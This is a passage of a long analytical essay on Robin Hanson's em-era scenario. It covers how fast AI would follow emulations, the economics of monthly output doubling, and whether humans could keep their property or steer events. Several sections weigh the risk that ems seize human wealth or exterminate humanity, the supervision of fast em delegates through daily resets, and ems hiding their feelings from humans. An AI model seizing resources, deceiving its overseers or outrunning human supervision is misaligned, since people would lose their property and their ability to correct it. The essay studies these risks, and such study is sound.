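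To raise ability itself, researchers would have to improve a brain that Salamon compared to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that any change may break something else. She pointed out that evolution improved brains by trying variations without understanding them, and that people could do the same. She also warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

Whether they would have time for this depends on how one measures time. Researchers could follow a thousand copies of an altered em through five years of study and work in less than two days of clock time, so they could run about 200 such trials in a row in a calendar year. But Hanson thinks research in general advances in step with the economy. By that measure, ten doublings of output amount to 150 years of progress at the industrial era's pace, or 75 if half of the growth came from adding ems. In about the last 75 years, neuroscientists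 have gone from working out the first good equations for a nerve impulse to mapping the wiring of a fly's brain. Another advance of that size would probably not be enough to redesign a human mind. But brain research would gain more from ems than almost any other field, so it could well go much faster than average.

In the Overcoming Bias post about what might follow the em era, Hanson suggested another way for ems to outgrow human limits. He guessed that they might discover a language for expressing and manipulating brain states, which they could use to share thoughts and to let extra hardware do some of their thinking. An em that could do that would be hard to call a human-level worker, even if nobody had modified its brain.

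### The second transition

Ems could also build a different kind of AI instead of modifying their own brains. Salamon argued that if human researchers can design a general AI, simulated human researchers can do it sooner. An em world would therefore last only until somebody built such an AI or something permanently stopped the research. Bostrom calls the arrival of this AI a *second transition*. The risk of developing ems first includes the dangers of both transitions.

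Bostrom gives several reasons why the second transition might be safer than going straight from humans to AI. A new AI would have less of an advantage because it would face a population of ems who were already numerous and fast. The gap between the AI and the minds trying to control it might also be smaller. If ems were cleverer than humans, they might do a better job of designing the AI. The first group to develop ems would also extend its lead, so it could work on AI without being rushed.

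Salamon gave numbers for the last of these. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project had a four-year lead in emulation and ran its ems at a thousand times human speed, the ems would experience four thousand years in which to work out how to build AI safely. But the lead would last that long only if the project kept its ems to itself, as Shulman expected and Hanson did not. The ems would also spend much of that time waiting for computers. At their speed, an AI experiment that took a month of computing would seem to last 83 years.

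Salamon saw an advantage in ems speeding up as computers do. She cited Yudkowsky's joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, because faster computers make dangerous AI easier to build. To ems, computers would seem to stop getting faster, and ems could keep better track of the AI programs they were testing.

Bostrom also worries that research on emulation might first produce *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person. Such an AI might have the power of a brain without any particular person's values, and the takeoff would then not start from a human mind. He concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect is unclear once the second is included. Salamon thought it more likely than not that emulation would improve the odds, but she was unsure whether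 anyone could make it come first.

### Ten doublings

Some readers of *The Age of Em* thought the second transition would follow so closely, perhaps within hours, that the em era was not worth studying. Hanson replied that he had asked AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5% to 10% of the way. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The economy doubles about every 15 years, so it would double 20 times in 300 years, the middle of that range. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain before AI reached human ability, and these would take ten months if the economy then doubled every month.

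The key assumption is that AI research speeds up at the same rate as the rest of the economy. Hanson thinks the economy grows today mainly because people find better ways of doing things in many fields at once, so anything that speeds up growth speeds up AI research by the same factor. Ems might help AI research in particular, because researchers could inspect their brain circuits in detail. Hanson doubted that this would even double its speed, because it is hard to learn programming by reading somebody else's tangled code. He also considered that AI research could lag behind economic growth. If half of the em economy's growth came from adding ems, output would double twice for every doubling in innovation.

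| Assumption | Doublings before other AI reaches human level | Clock time | Time for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research keeps pace with the economy | 10 | 10 months | 830 years |
| AI research speeds up twice as much as other research | 5 | 5 months | 420 years |
| Half of growth comes from adding ems | 20 | 20 months | 1,700 years |
| Both | 10 | 10 months | 830 years |

Even the shortest of these would give a kilo-em several centuries of history, as Hanson argued. The answer also matches his estimate from past eras.

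But the calculation leaves out the five-year ramp, during which output would double 11.5 times. If the em era lasted ten doublings, it would end before the ramp did, and the economy would reach monthly doubling only at about the time ems were displaced. If it lasted 20, monthly doubling would continue for eight or nine months. The em era would still last a few calendar years, but the settled society that Hanson describes would take up less of that time.

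### A million researchers at a million times human speed

The claim that the em era would last only hours rests on a calculation. If somebody ran a million ems, each a hundred times as good as the average AI researcher, at a million times human speed, they would do 10^14 researcher-years of work in a year. The field had only ever had about a thousand average researchers at a time, so progress would be 100 billion times faster, and three centuries of progress at the earlier rate would take a tenth of a second. The reward for building the first AI of this kind would be large enough to pay for the whole effort.

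Hanson first replied that an em at a million times human speed costs at least a million times as much to run as one at human speed. This team would therefore cost as much as a trillion human-speed ems, about the whole workforce in his scenario. If the economy could spare only 1% of its workers for AI research, it would have to grow a hundredfold, or nearly seven more doublings, before it could afford the team.

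Hanson also argued that a firm able to speed up AI research in this way could do the same in any field that doesn't have to wait for physical processes, so AI would not pull far ahead of other fields. Luck and circumstances partly explain why some researchers publish a hundred times as much as others, and young copies of a star researcher set to work on other problems would not all become stars. Most useful innovation comes from outside formal research, and advances in one field depend on advances in others. Measurements suggest that progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers than in proportion to it, he wrote. If progress were proportional, countries that spend heavily on research should grow much faster than others, and they don't.

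That last piece of evidence is weak, because ideas cross borders and a country can grow by using research done elsewhere. The square root is better supported, but it would not be enough on its own to make the em era last. The square root of the hundred-billion-fold speed-up is about 316,000, so three centuries of progress would still take only about eight hours.

The reply about cost matters more, because at first there are few ems to hire. Suppose they start out doing the work of a million people, this doubles every month, and 1% of it goes to AI research. Suppose also that AI is 150 years from human level at the pace set by a thousand researchers, as it would be if ems arrived halfway. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the ems finish in about seven months. If it is proportional to the square root of that number, they need about 15. Hanson's ten months falls between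 these figures. The argument over diminishing returns matters less than it seems to, because the workforce grows so fast that even a severe penalty on large teams adds only eight months.

A crash programme, with every em working on AI from the first day, would be faster. By the same calculation, it would take about five weeks with proportional returns and nearly nine months with square-root returns. Both are far longer than a few hours, provided that the AI was really 150 years away.

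### Conventional AI got ahead

Alexander had criticised that figure in 2016. Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, which put human-level AI less than 50 years away, and relied on informal conversations instead. Yet his estimate that emulation was about a century off came from a few enthusiastic futurists, and as far as Alexander could tell he had not asked any neuroscientists. Hanson had also cited a study of agricultural research and crop yields as evidence that extra funding would not speed up AI progress.

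Alexander was right about the order, since AI is advancing quickly while nobody has emulated even a mouse. Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Aaronson thinks the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, has already begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed". In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

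Conventional AI also seems unlikely to stop at human level. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gave a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than four, and 75% that it takes less than ten. He reasoned that in many domains AI went from below a child's level to an expert's in a few years, and that the distance from expert to genius is shorter. An em would start at human level and probably stay there, but on Alexander's estimate conventional AI would pass through that level in a few years, probably before businesses had finished adopting the human-level version.

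Hanson's method gives a different result if other AI is already close to human level. Suppose somebody built a working em tomorrow, when other AI was still ten years from human level at the ordinary pace. Ten years is two-thirds of a 15-year doubling. On the five-year ramp, the economy would grow that much in about 28 months, so other AI would catch up when output was still doubling only every 16 months or so. If half of the growth came from adding ems, other AI would catch up after about three years, when output was doubling every eight months. Human-level workers would not see monthly doubling in either case.

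Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, when he gave a talk on it at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico, but he has become more cautious about when it might happen. In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview about ten years after the book, he said he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the em future would arrive later than he had hoped. He said that ems are "not obviously" the first kind of AI we will get, but he still saw "a substantial chance" that they would be the first to reach human level. He also defended the book by arguing that if the future deserves a hundred books, a scenario with a 1% chance deserves one, and he thought this one had at least that chance. On the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he and the host discussed full human-level AI arriving in the next 60 to 90 years, and a pause in innovation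 lasting several centuries.

These views are consistent if he thinks today's AI is still far from human level by an economist's standard of doing nearly all jobs. AI's small effect on output so far gives this some support, but the pace of AI progress is harder to reconcile with it. Ems would have a substantial chance only if that progress slowed drastically for decades while brain science continued to advance.

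*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later forecast of Hanson's that doesn't depend on ems. In this forecast, the economy will probably enter a transition lasting about a decade some time in the next few centuries, and may then double every few months or faster. A decade is twice as long as the ramp he suggested in 2008, and a steady climb over that time would count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

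Emulation might still be developed using a partly controlled AI, as Salamon also mentioned. With AI this far ahead, that now seems the most likely route. But ems built that way would enter an economy that already had AI better than people at brain research, so employers would have little reason to fill jobs with copies of humans.

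## What daily life would be like for biological humans

If ems did come first, nearly everyone now alive would live through the change at ordinary human speed. A gentle change could mean one that barely disturbs daily life, one that people can understand as it happens, or one that they can steer. Daily life could stay undisturbed even if people could neither understand the change nor steer it. When Hanson reassures people about the em era, he is nearly always talking about how little it would disturb daily life.

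### A year or two of ordinary life

Families, towns and habits don't usually change much in the year or two that the em era would last. Hanson expects the human world to look mostly as it did before, apart from a few quick changes from outside, through wars, a flood of new products, and sudden moves in wages, interest rates and land rents. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, an Overcoming Bias post answering Bryan Caplan's critical review, he wrote that "very little happens to biological humans during the em era" and gave this as his reason for saying so little about them.

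A woman who became pregnant when monthly doubling began would give birth in an economy 500 times larger, and the era would end at about the time her child was learning to walk. A drug trial that had to follow patients for two years would also outlast the era, however many brilliant ems worked on the drug. Products with immediate effects would spread faster. An em doctor or lawyer running at human speed would cost little more than the hardware, so most households could have one on call.

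Caplan called Hanson's claim "bizarre" in a second post on Econlib, because people would become rich and idle almost overnight. He asked how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to status, party politics and religion. Hanson's own talks support Caplan. In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson says humans must retire "at once, for good". Some 3.5 billion people have jobs, and work determines when most of them get up, whom they see and what they think they are good at. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and offices within weeks and billions of people changed their routines, so a year is plenty of time for daily life to change. Homes, friendships and meals might stay much the same, but people would spend their weekdays differently.

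The physical surroundings are also less secure than Hanson suggests. The em cities might be too hot or toxic for humans. Hanson (2016) argues in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that ems could easily buy the rest of the planet but wouldn't bother, except to secure energy, raw materials and cooling. Those needs could be enormous. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts. If energy use grew in step with output, ten doublings would bring it to 20,000 trillion watts, about a sixth of all the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, with roughly ten times the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

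Hanson expects the energy needed for each computation to fall during the era, so the real figure would be lower, but it would have to be far lower for people to keep the weather they are used to. Ems could also move their industry off the planet. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply to Caplan started from the world's yearly output of cement and calculated that industry, if it doubled every month, could surround the sun with thin solar cells in about two years, which would be a major change for people on Earth.

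### What savings would be worth

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that wages would fall while total wealth rose. Humans own the land, factories, shares and patents from which the em economy would grow, so as a group they would be its first investors. Hanson thinks asset values should double about as fast as the economy. If both doubled every month, savings that kept pace would grow 4,096-fold in a year, turning $10,000 into $41 million.

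Very little money would then be enough to live on. If savings doubled every month, someone with $8,000 could withdraw $4,000 at the start of each month for as long as the doubling lasted, because the remaining $4,000 would grow back to $8,000 before the next withdrawal. With the same withdrawals, a starting balance of $9,000 would pass $4 million within a year, while one of $7,000 would fall to $6,000, then $4,000, and run out with the third withdrawal.

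People would need more savings in the early years, because they might lose their jobs before growth became fast. On the five-year ramp, someone who lost all wages on the first day would need about 2.6 years of living costs, or $125,000 at the same rate of spending. Someone who kept working for two more years would need about $52,000. These sums optimistically assume that savings grow as fast as output. Much of the gain would go to the owners of em firms and their hardware, and an ordinary pension fund would share in it only if those firms sold shares to the public.

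In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson expects the change to benefit most humans materially but leave them "a far smaller fractional influence on the world". If human assets grew a thousandfold in a year while all assets grew 4,096-fold, humans would be a thousand times richer but own about a quarter of the world. Their share of the vote might be even smaller. Hanson thinks "one em, one vote" would fail because ems run at such different speeds, and that em governments might weight votes by speed instead. A billion kilo-ems would then have a trillion votes. If all 8 billion humans could vote in the same elections, they would have 0.8% of the total.

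Caplan thinks Hanson makes this sound worse than it is. He argued that if foragers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginalised, even if they never ran a company. He also asked whether anyone should pity General Motors' main shareholders for not assembling the cars. Hanson accepts that humans could own most of the em world for a while and decide how to spend its spare resources. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he estimates that the share of income humans control would slowly fall. Caplan expects it to stay at 100%, because he thinks ems would be slaves and own nothing.

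Caplan is right that owners have influence, but few people own much. The poorer half of the world's adults hold about 2% of its wealth. Most people influence the world mainly through their work, their votes and their ability to strike or fight. Humans as a group might keep control of the em economy through their shares, but the typical human would lose nearly all the influence that comes from being useful.

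### People who own nothing

Hanson says that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. In a talk to religious futurists, Hanson said that some past societies had looked after such people and others had not, so the outcome "probably varies". Mechanize's *Life after work* also says that people with almost nothing might live dreary lives or starve, though it expects even small holdings to pay for a comfortable retirement. Mechanize wants to automate all jobs, so it has an interest in the matter.

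Preventing this would cost very little compared with output. Paying all 8.2 billion people $20,000 a year would take about $165 trillion, which is more than the whole world now produces but only about 0.05% of world output by the end of the five-year ramp. The obstacle is collecting the money, because ems would work in a few cities in a few countries, and governments elsewhere couldn't tax them. People in those other countries would depend on foreign charity or on assets they already owned abroad.

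Hanson has proposed insurance that workers could buy in case robots take most jobs. In Overcoming Bias' *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he splits a share in a broad fund of stocks, bonds or property into two claims. One becomes the full share if robots take most jobs before a certain date, and the other becomes the full share if they don't. Exactly one will pay out, so together they are always worth as much as the share, and splitting it carries no risk. Workers buy the claim that pays if the jobs disappear, and investors who doubt that this will happen buy the other. As the date approaches, workers switch to claims with a later date.

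If traders put the chance of mass automation at 5%, a claim on a $100 share that paid out only if it happened would cost about $5, so a worker could insure the $125,000 needed at the start of the ramp for around $6,000. The claims would cost more if buyers expected share prices to soar once robots took over. Somebody would have to judge whether robots had taken "most" jobs. People with no savings couldn't afford even cheap claims unless a government bought them for them. Hanson told MIT IDE that because the change could be so quick, people should make such arrangements beforehand instead of waiting for clear signs.

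Some goods would stay scarce however large the economy became. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay about AI that can do everything people can, points out that prices would therefore still determine who got what. Factories could double the supply of computers in a month, but they could not make more land. If land rents rose with output, a plot that now rents for $1,000 a month would rent for $4.1 million a month after a year of monthly doublings. A tenant whose savings had grown as fast could pay as easily as before, but one on a fixed pension would be homeless by the second or third month.

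The price of land far from the em cities might not rise nearly as fast, since ems would have little use for it. But humans who had become thousands of times richer would bid against one another for the best places to live, and power companies might want farmland for solar panels. Someone who owned a house and a field would be much safer than someone who had to buy shelter and food each month.

### Forty generations a year

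All of this assumes that ems would keep respecting human property. Hanson's "reasonable hope" is that they would treat humans the way workers today treat retirees. Workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because they have personal ties to them and partly because doing so would threaten the laws and banks that everyone relies on.

Caplan objected on Econlib in June 2016 that a small risk adds up quickly at em speeds. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing what humans own, he put the chance of a seizure at around 40% a year. That figure implies about a hundred generations a year. But if ems ran at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasted 25 subjective years, there would be 40 generations a year. The chance that humans kept their property through all of them would be 0.995^40, or 82%, which leaves a risk of 18% in one year and 33% in two.

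| Length of an em generation | Generations in a calendar year | Risk in one year | Risk in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 subjective years | 10 | 5% | 10% |

The last row may suit Hanson's ems best, since they would work for about a century before retiring, and most would be copies of the same thousand people. But even in that row, the risk is far higher than anyone would accept from a bank. With 25-year generations, each generation's risk would have to be below one in 8,000 to keep the total risk over two years under 1%.

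The calculation assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of the others. But much of the uncertainty is about which kind of em society would develop, and that might be settled early. For example, there might be a 95% chance that ems never seize anything and a 5% chance that they turn out to be hostile, with a 10% risk of seizure in each generation if they do. The risk from the first generation is still 0.5%, but the total after 40 generations is only about 5%, because it can't exceed the chance that ems are hostile.

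Caplan thinks the risk would rise over time. In a later summary on Econlib, he argued that within a few generations ems would develop a separate identity and their own social networks, while humans held most of the wealth and contributed nothing. Those are the conditions in which groups turn on each other. If the risk per generation climbed steadily from 0.5% to 1% over the first calendar year, the total risk for that year would be 26% instead of 18%.

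There are reasons to expect ems and humans to become estranged more slowly. A scanned person's mother would probably still be alive when the era ended, and firms could keep starting new workers from early copies who remembered her. Ems would also be less tempted to seize human property if Hanson is right that the human share of income would fall. Taking half of the world's wealth from idle owners could double the income of poor ems, but taking a thousandth would hardly be worth a fight. A smaller share would therefore make humans safer, but it would also reduce their influence.

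The 0.5% was only an illustration, so none of this gives a firm number. But Caplan's argument establishes that human wealth would depend on em institutions staying stable for many centuries of em history, not just for a year or two.

### Whether ems would protect their retirees

Hanson replied that Caplan had read more reassurance into his words than he could offer, and that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". Caplan answered that this didn't address the calculation, which he thought implied that ems would probably wipe humans out within a year. But by his own figure of 40%, humans would more likely survive that year than not. He had also switched from ems taking people's property to ems killing them, though people who could no longer earn a wage might die without their property.

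They returned to the subject in a public debate that October. Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted a 30% chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of being created. Hanson replied in the comments that he had meant at most 30%, and that he wasn't sure what he had actually said. Even as an upper limit, 30% is a startlingly high risk for a future in which humans are supposed to retire comfortably.

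Hanson's best argument for a lower figure is that ems would have retirees of their own. A kilo-em would retire after about five weeks of clock time and live off its savings, as humans would. Every working em could expect to depend on the same property rights within weeks. Hanson expects retired ems to be allies of humans in keeping em society stable, and they would worry about a law that let workers rob humans.

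These allies would be slow, and Hanson himself compares retired ems to the ghosts of literature, who don't know much and can't influence much. A working em could also support a law that took property from humans but protected ems, since no em would expect to become human. Many societies have taken property from one minority while protecting everyone else's.

Long-lived investments have a mixed record among humans. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790 on condition that it grow for 200 years, and the cities received it. The Bolsheviks cancelled Russia's foreign debts in 1918, and the tsar's foreign lenders lost nearly everything they were owed. Kilo-ems would live through 200 years in about ten weeks, so anyone who held em shares for a year would be relying on those shares being honored through five such periods in a row.

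Hanson prefers to rely on law more than on goodwill. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes him comparing a future with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mostly needs the locals to respect property. He argues that robots can't easily abandon the law they share with humans if they also use it to settle disputes among themselves. This would protect humans best if ems owned property too. In Caplan's scenario, ems are enslaved and humans hold all the wealth, so ems would have no property to lose if the system fell. Caplan answers that owners would copy docile people, so ems would pose no serious threat.

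In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud doubted that good institutions would survive once they stopped being useful to the state. He argued that Western governments have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. Today's pensioners are not needed for either role, but they can vote, and their children and grandchildren work. Humans in the em era would have few protections beyond their shares and their surviving ties to the people who had been scanned.

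Hanson thinks the larger danger in the long run is that em society would break down. If ems fought a major war or revolution every 500 subjective years, one would come about every six calendar months. Much of the fighting would take place over computer networks, but humans would depend on em-run power, banks and supplies, so they could lose everything even if no one meant to harm them. Hanson also tells audiences to worry less about the em era than about whatever comes after it. His forecast covers only the first two years after ems take over, while someone who retired at forty when that happened would need an income for another forty years.

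## Whether biological humans could understand and steer events

People could keep their homes and savings through the em era without understanding what was happening in the em cities or being able to change it. For the change to be gentle in these other two senses, people would have to absorb events as fast as ems produced them and make decisions before growth made those decisions obsolete.

### A day's news

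Ems would be much easier to understand than most other machine minds. In the *Introduction* to his book, Hanson expects them to remember a past and look forward to a future, to feel hope, shame and tiredness, and to have friends, lovers and bosses. A human reader could therefore make sense of an em scandal or strike. Hanson describes their whole society with ordinary economics and sociology, which would be much bolder for minds unlike ours. A newspaper could send an em reporter to live in an em city for a subjective year and have the finished article in under nine hours.

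Biological humans would have trouble understanding and steering events because so much would happen each day. A kilo-em lives through 2.7 years in a clock day, so a billion of them would live through 2.7 billion years a day, about a third of what all of humanity now lives through in a year.

Much of the time that ems experience in one human day would be uneventful, because their economy would change slowly relative to how fast they think. If output doubles every month, one day brings about as much growth as six months do now. If half of that growth comes from adding ems, the day brings only about three months' worth of new methods and products. But careers, feuds and elections would run at the speed of the minds involved, so a day could include 2.7 years of politics.

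No human could follow 2.7 years of em events every day in the detail of a daily paper, but following an outline is more realistic. A history book that gives 500 pages to a century covers 2.7 years in about 14 pages, which a person could read over breakfast. Historians normally need time to find out which events mattered, and a kilo-em historian would be looking back on last week from 19 years later. Humans could therefore understand last week very well, but the ems in charge would regard it as the previous generation's business.

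Ems might also become harder for humans to understand. People often catch a lie from the speaker's face, but Hanson pointed out in 1994 that ems might have conscious control over their expressions. In the book he expects them to use software to hide their feelings from outsiders. Their language and customs would also drift, because they would live through a thousand subjective years in each calendar year. Few English speakers today can read the English of a thousand years ago. Long lives and good recordings would slow the drift, and firms could start new copies from early scans to act as interpreters. Humans would then depend on the interpreters being honest and well informed.

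### Decisions and doublings

Governments would have trouble even knowing how large the economy was. Statisticians in many rich countries publish their first estimate of a quarter's output about a month after the quarter ends. If output doubled every month, the economy would be nearly five times its average size for that quarter when the estimate was published, and 38 times that size when the next one appeared.

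Most decisions take longer than that:

| Process | Clock time | Doublings of output | Growth in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's emergency Covid-19 law, from introduction to royal assent | 6 days | 0.2 | 15% |
| A six-week election campaign | 6 weeks | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| A yearly budget | 12 months | 12 | 4,096 times |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 39 | The em era would be over |
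| A four-year term of office | 48 months | 48 | The em era would be over |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. An em era of a year or two that began with the proposal would have ended while lawmakers were still negotiating. In a country with four-year terms, a one-year em era would have only a one in four chance of including a scheduled election, so most voters would live through it under a government they had chosen for other reasons.

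The ramp gives people more of a chance. Suppose it lasts five years, as Hanson guesses, and a government needs 39 months to pass a law. If the government proposed the law on the first day of the ramp, the law would take effect when output was doubling about every six months. If it waited a year to be sure that something unusual was happening, output would be doubling every two months when the law took effect. Two years into the ramp, the change would be obvious, with output growing by about 45% a year, but a law proposed then would come too late, after output had begun doubling every month.

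### Guyana and Covid-19

Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, began producing oil off its coast in December 2019, and its economy grew by about 60% in 2022. At that rate, output doubles every 17 months. On the five-year ramp, the whole world would reach this pace after about two and a quarter years.

Guyana's government kept functioning and set up a fund for the oil money, but conditions for steering the boom were unusually good. ExxonMobil announced the discovery in 2015, more than four years before the first oil, and the growth came from one industry that foreign experts already understood. The rest of the world carried on at its usual speed, so the country could import engineers, lawyers and advice.

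Even so, the most important decision came early. In 2016 the government agreed to an oil contract that gave Guyana a 2% royalty and half of the profits. Critics thought this was far too little, and ministers in the next government also complained about the terms but declined to reopen them. After the March 2020 election, the parties disputed the result for five months. That delay was manageable for Guyana, but in an economy that doubled every month, output would have grown 32-fold in that time.

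In much of Europe, Covid-19 infections doubled about every three days before governments stepped in, roughly ten times as fast as Hanson's ems would double output. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and Britain ordered people to stay at home 53 days later, long enough for almost 18 doublings at that pace. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who had advised the government, told a parliamentary committee that June that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved deaths.

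If a government took 53 days to react to ems, as Britain did with the virus, the em economy's output would have grown 3.3-fold by then, which is fewer than two doublings. Parliaments can also legislate quickly in an emergency, as the six-day law shows. So the usual pace of legislation makes steering events look harder than it would be.

The virus was in other ways an easier problem. Everyone wanted fewer infections, officials could count cases and deaths, and keeping people apart was a crude method but certain to help. Ems would bring wealth as well as danger, so people would disagree about whether to slow them down at all. Locking down the em cities would also cut off the income that humans had come to live on, and the longer a government waited, the more a lockdown would cost.

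### A century in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In that version, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and the atom bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

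If everything sped up equally, including people, the same history would take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry because human thought and official schedules would not speed up along with technology. They suggest imagining the last hundred years with the same inventions on the same dates, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The em era would be much more extreme, fitting 75 to 150 years of progress into ten months. At 90 to 180 times the usual speed, the equivalent of the Second World War would last 12 to 24 days. In the waking-hours version, humans would be conscious for 6 to 11 minutes a day. A crisis involving only ems could be shorter still, and humans would hear about it afterwards. Thirteen subjective days for a kilo-em take 19 minutes of clock time.

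The paper's main point is that hard decisions would arrive in quick succession, and many would be difficult to reverse. The issues include new weapons, seizures of power, claims on resources in space, and the rights of digital minds. Ems would make the rights of digital minds urgent at once, because lawmakers would have to settle whether a firm may delete a copy that wants to live, and whether someone can own an em at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the owners of digital minds to play down any moral claims those minds have, which makes slow deliberation risky. If a parliament debated the question for six months, there would be about 64 times as many ems by the time it ruled, and a whole industry would already be relying on the answer that suited it.

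They expect enormous benefits from faster progress and don't claim that it is worse overall. They also expect fields that need slow experiments to lag behind mathematics and software. That lag would give regulators some relief in medicine, but less in Hanson's scenario, where factories also double every month.

### "Impressive but manageable"

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote that the takeoff had already started and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He argued that people who are amazed by an AI soon start wondering when it will do the next thing. Future progress looks vertical, he wrote, but people experience it gradually, and "it's one smooth curve".

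The past few years support Altman's account of how AI progress feels to people living through it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalled that daily life carried on when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test by conversing as a person would. The article also offered a less comforting explanation for the calm. Most people still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and hadn't noticed how much more it could do. In his reply to Altman, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked him for his candour but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

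Whether people can manage a change depends on how long a doubling takes compared with how long they need to respond, so even smooth growth can be too fast to manage. Altman is right about the mathematics of steady growth. Output that doubles every month rises by about 2.3% a day, and each day would seem much like the last. Epidemics can grow just as smoothly. When infections double every three days, they rise by only 26% a day, yet in March 2020 hospitals in northern Italy ran out of intensive care beds within weeks.

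The curve would also change shape. The doubling time shortens 180-fold over the five-year ramp, so people who judged from experience how much notice they would get would keep overestimating it. Altman's comparison of 2025 with 2020 covers five years in which AI improved enormously while the world economy grew at its usual rate. It is much better evidence of how people adapt to surprising software than of how they would adapt to an economy that grew too fast for their laws to keep up.

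Altman also argues that "people are capable of adapting to almost anything" and will find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. That adjustment took generations, and much of it happened because children took up different work from their parents, but no one would grow up during the em era. He thinks people will keep a lasting advantage over machines because they care about other people and don't care much about machines. Ems would weaken this advantage, because each would be a copy of a person, with that person's jokes and memories, and many people would care about them.

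Altman's essay is a reasonable forecast of daily life, and he and Hanson largely agree about that. He says much less about who would steer events. He proposes two steps, first making sure AI systems act on what people collectively want and then spreading access to them widely. He hopes society will learn from its mistakes and adapt quickly, but learning from mistakes requires seeing their results, and for many policies that takes longer than the em era would last.

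### Sending someone faster

The most direct remedy is for humans to have some of their own people work at em speed. A legislature could have a trusted person scanned and run the em at 1,000 times human speed. The em could then do two years' worth of hearings and negotiation in about 17 and a half hours. The cost would be trivial in an economy of that size, but scanning would end the first delegates' biological lives.

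Supervising the delegates would be the hard part. A delegate who thought a thousand times faster than a human and reported to parliament once a day would experience 2.7 years between instructions. The East India Company had a milder version of this problem in the eighteenth century, when a letter from London took about half a year to reach Calcutta. Between 1757 and 1765 the company's officers in India turned a trading business into the ruler of Bengal, and the directors in London learned of each step months later. The officers weren't necessarily disobeying, since no instructions covered most of what they did.

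Shulman's idea of resetting copies to a saved state would help here. Parliament could start a fresh copy of the delegate each morning, which would spend three subjective months, or a little over two hours, studying the situation and checking its predecessor's work. This would keep the delegate's values close to those of the person parliament chose. But members of parliament would still have to vote on matters they had heard about that morning, on advice they could not check.

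Hanson describes another device that could help, which he calls a safe. Two ems each put a short-lived copy of themselves into a sealed computer that can send out only a single yes or no. One copy can then show the other its secrets. A human government's em could use a safe to inspect an em city's confidential records and report only whether the city was keeping a treaty. The inspection could take a month of subjective time but only 44 minutes of real time.

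These tools would also be useful to other governments. Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among ems, because leaders could run faster than their subjects, fill sensitive posts with copies of themselves and use safes to reassure citizens. If a country relied on fast delegates, those delegates might become its government, and the only steering humans had done would be choosing whom to scan.

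MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that the usefulness of clever AI advisers depends on whether officials are allowed to use them and willing to listen. In 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Governments that wanted em delegates would need to change such rules beforehand, since changing them could take longer than the delegates' term of service.

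### Limits on copying and speed

Instead of speeding up their own side, humans could try to slow down the ems, most simply by limiting their speed. Output would still double about every month, because firms could replace each kilo-em with a thousand ems running at human speed. But negotiation and supervision would be much easier if humans and ems ran at the same speed, and the limit would also slow the turnover of em generations that worried Caplan. The drawback is that ems, like humans, would have only about a month to plan for each doubling, whereas a kilo-em experiences a lifetime in that period.

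To slow the growth itself, governments would have to limit the number of copies or the hardware they run on. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could do this but would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He explains in his 1994 article that a limit would have to bind nearly everybody, because if even a few uploads are willing to keep copying themselves for low pay, their copies soon fill the market and wages fall anyway.

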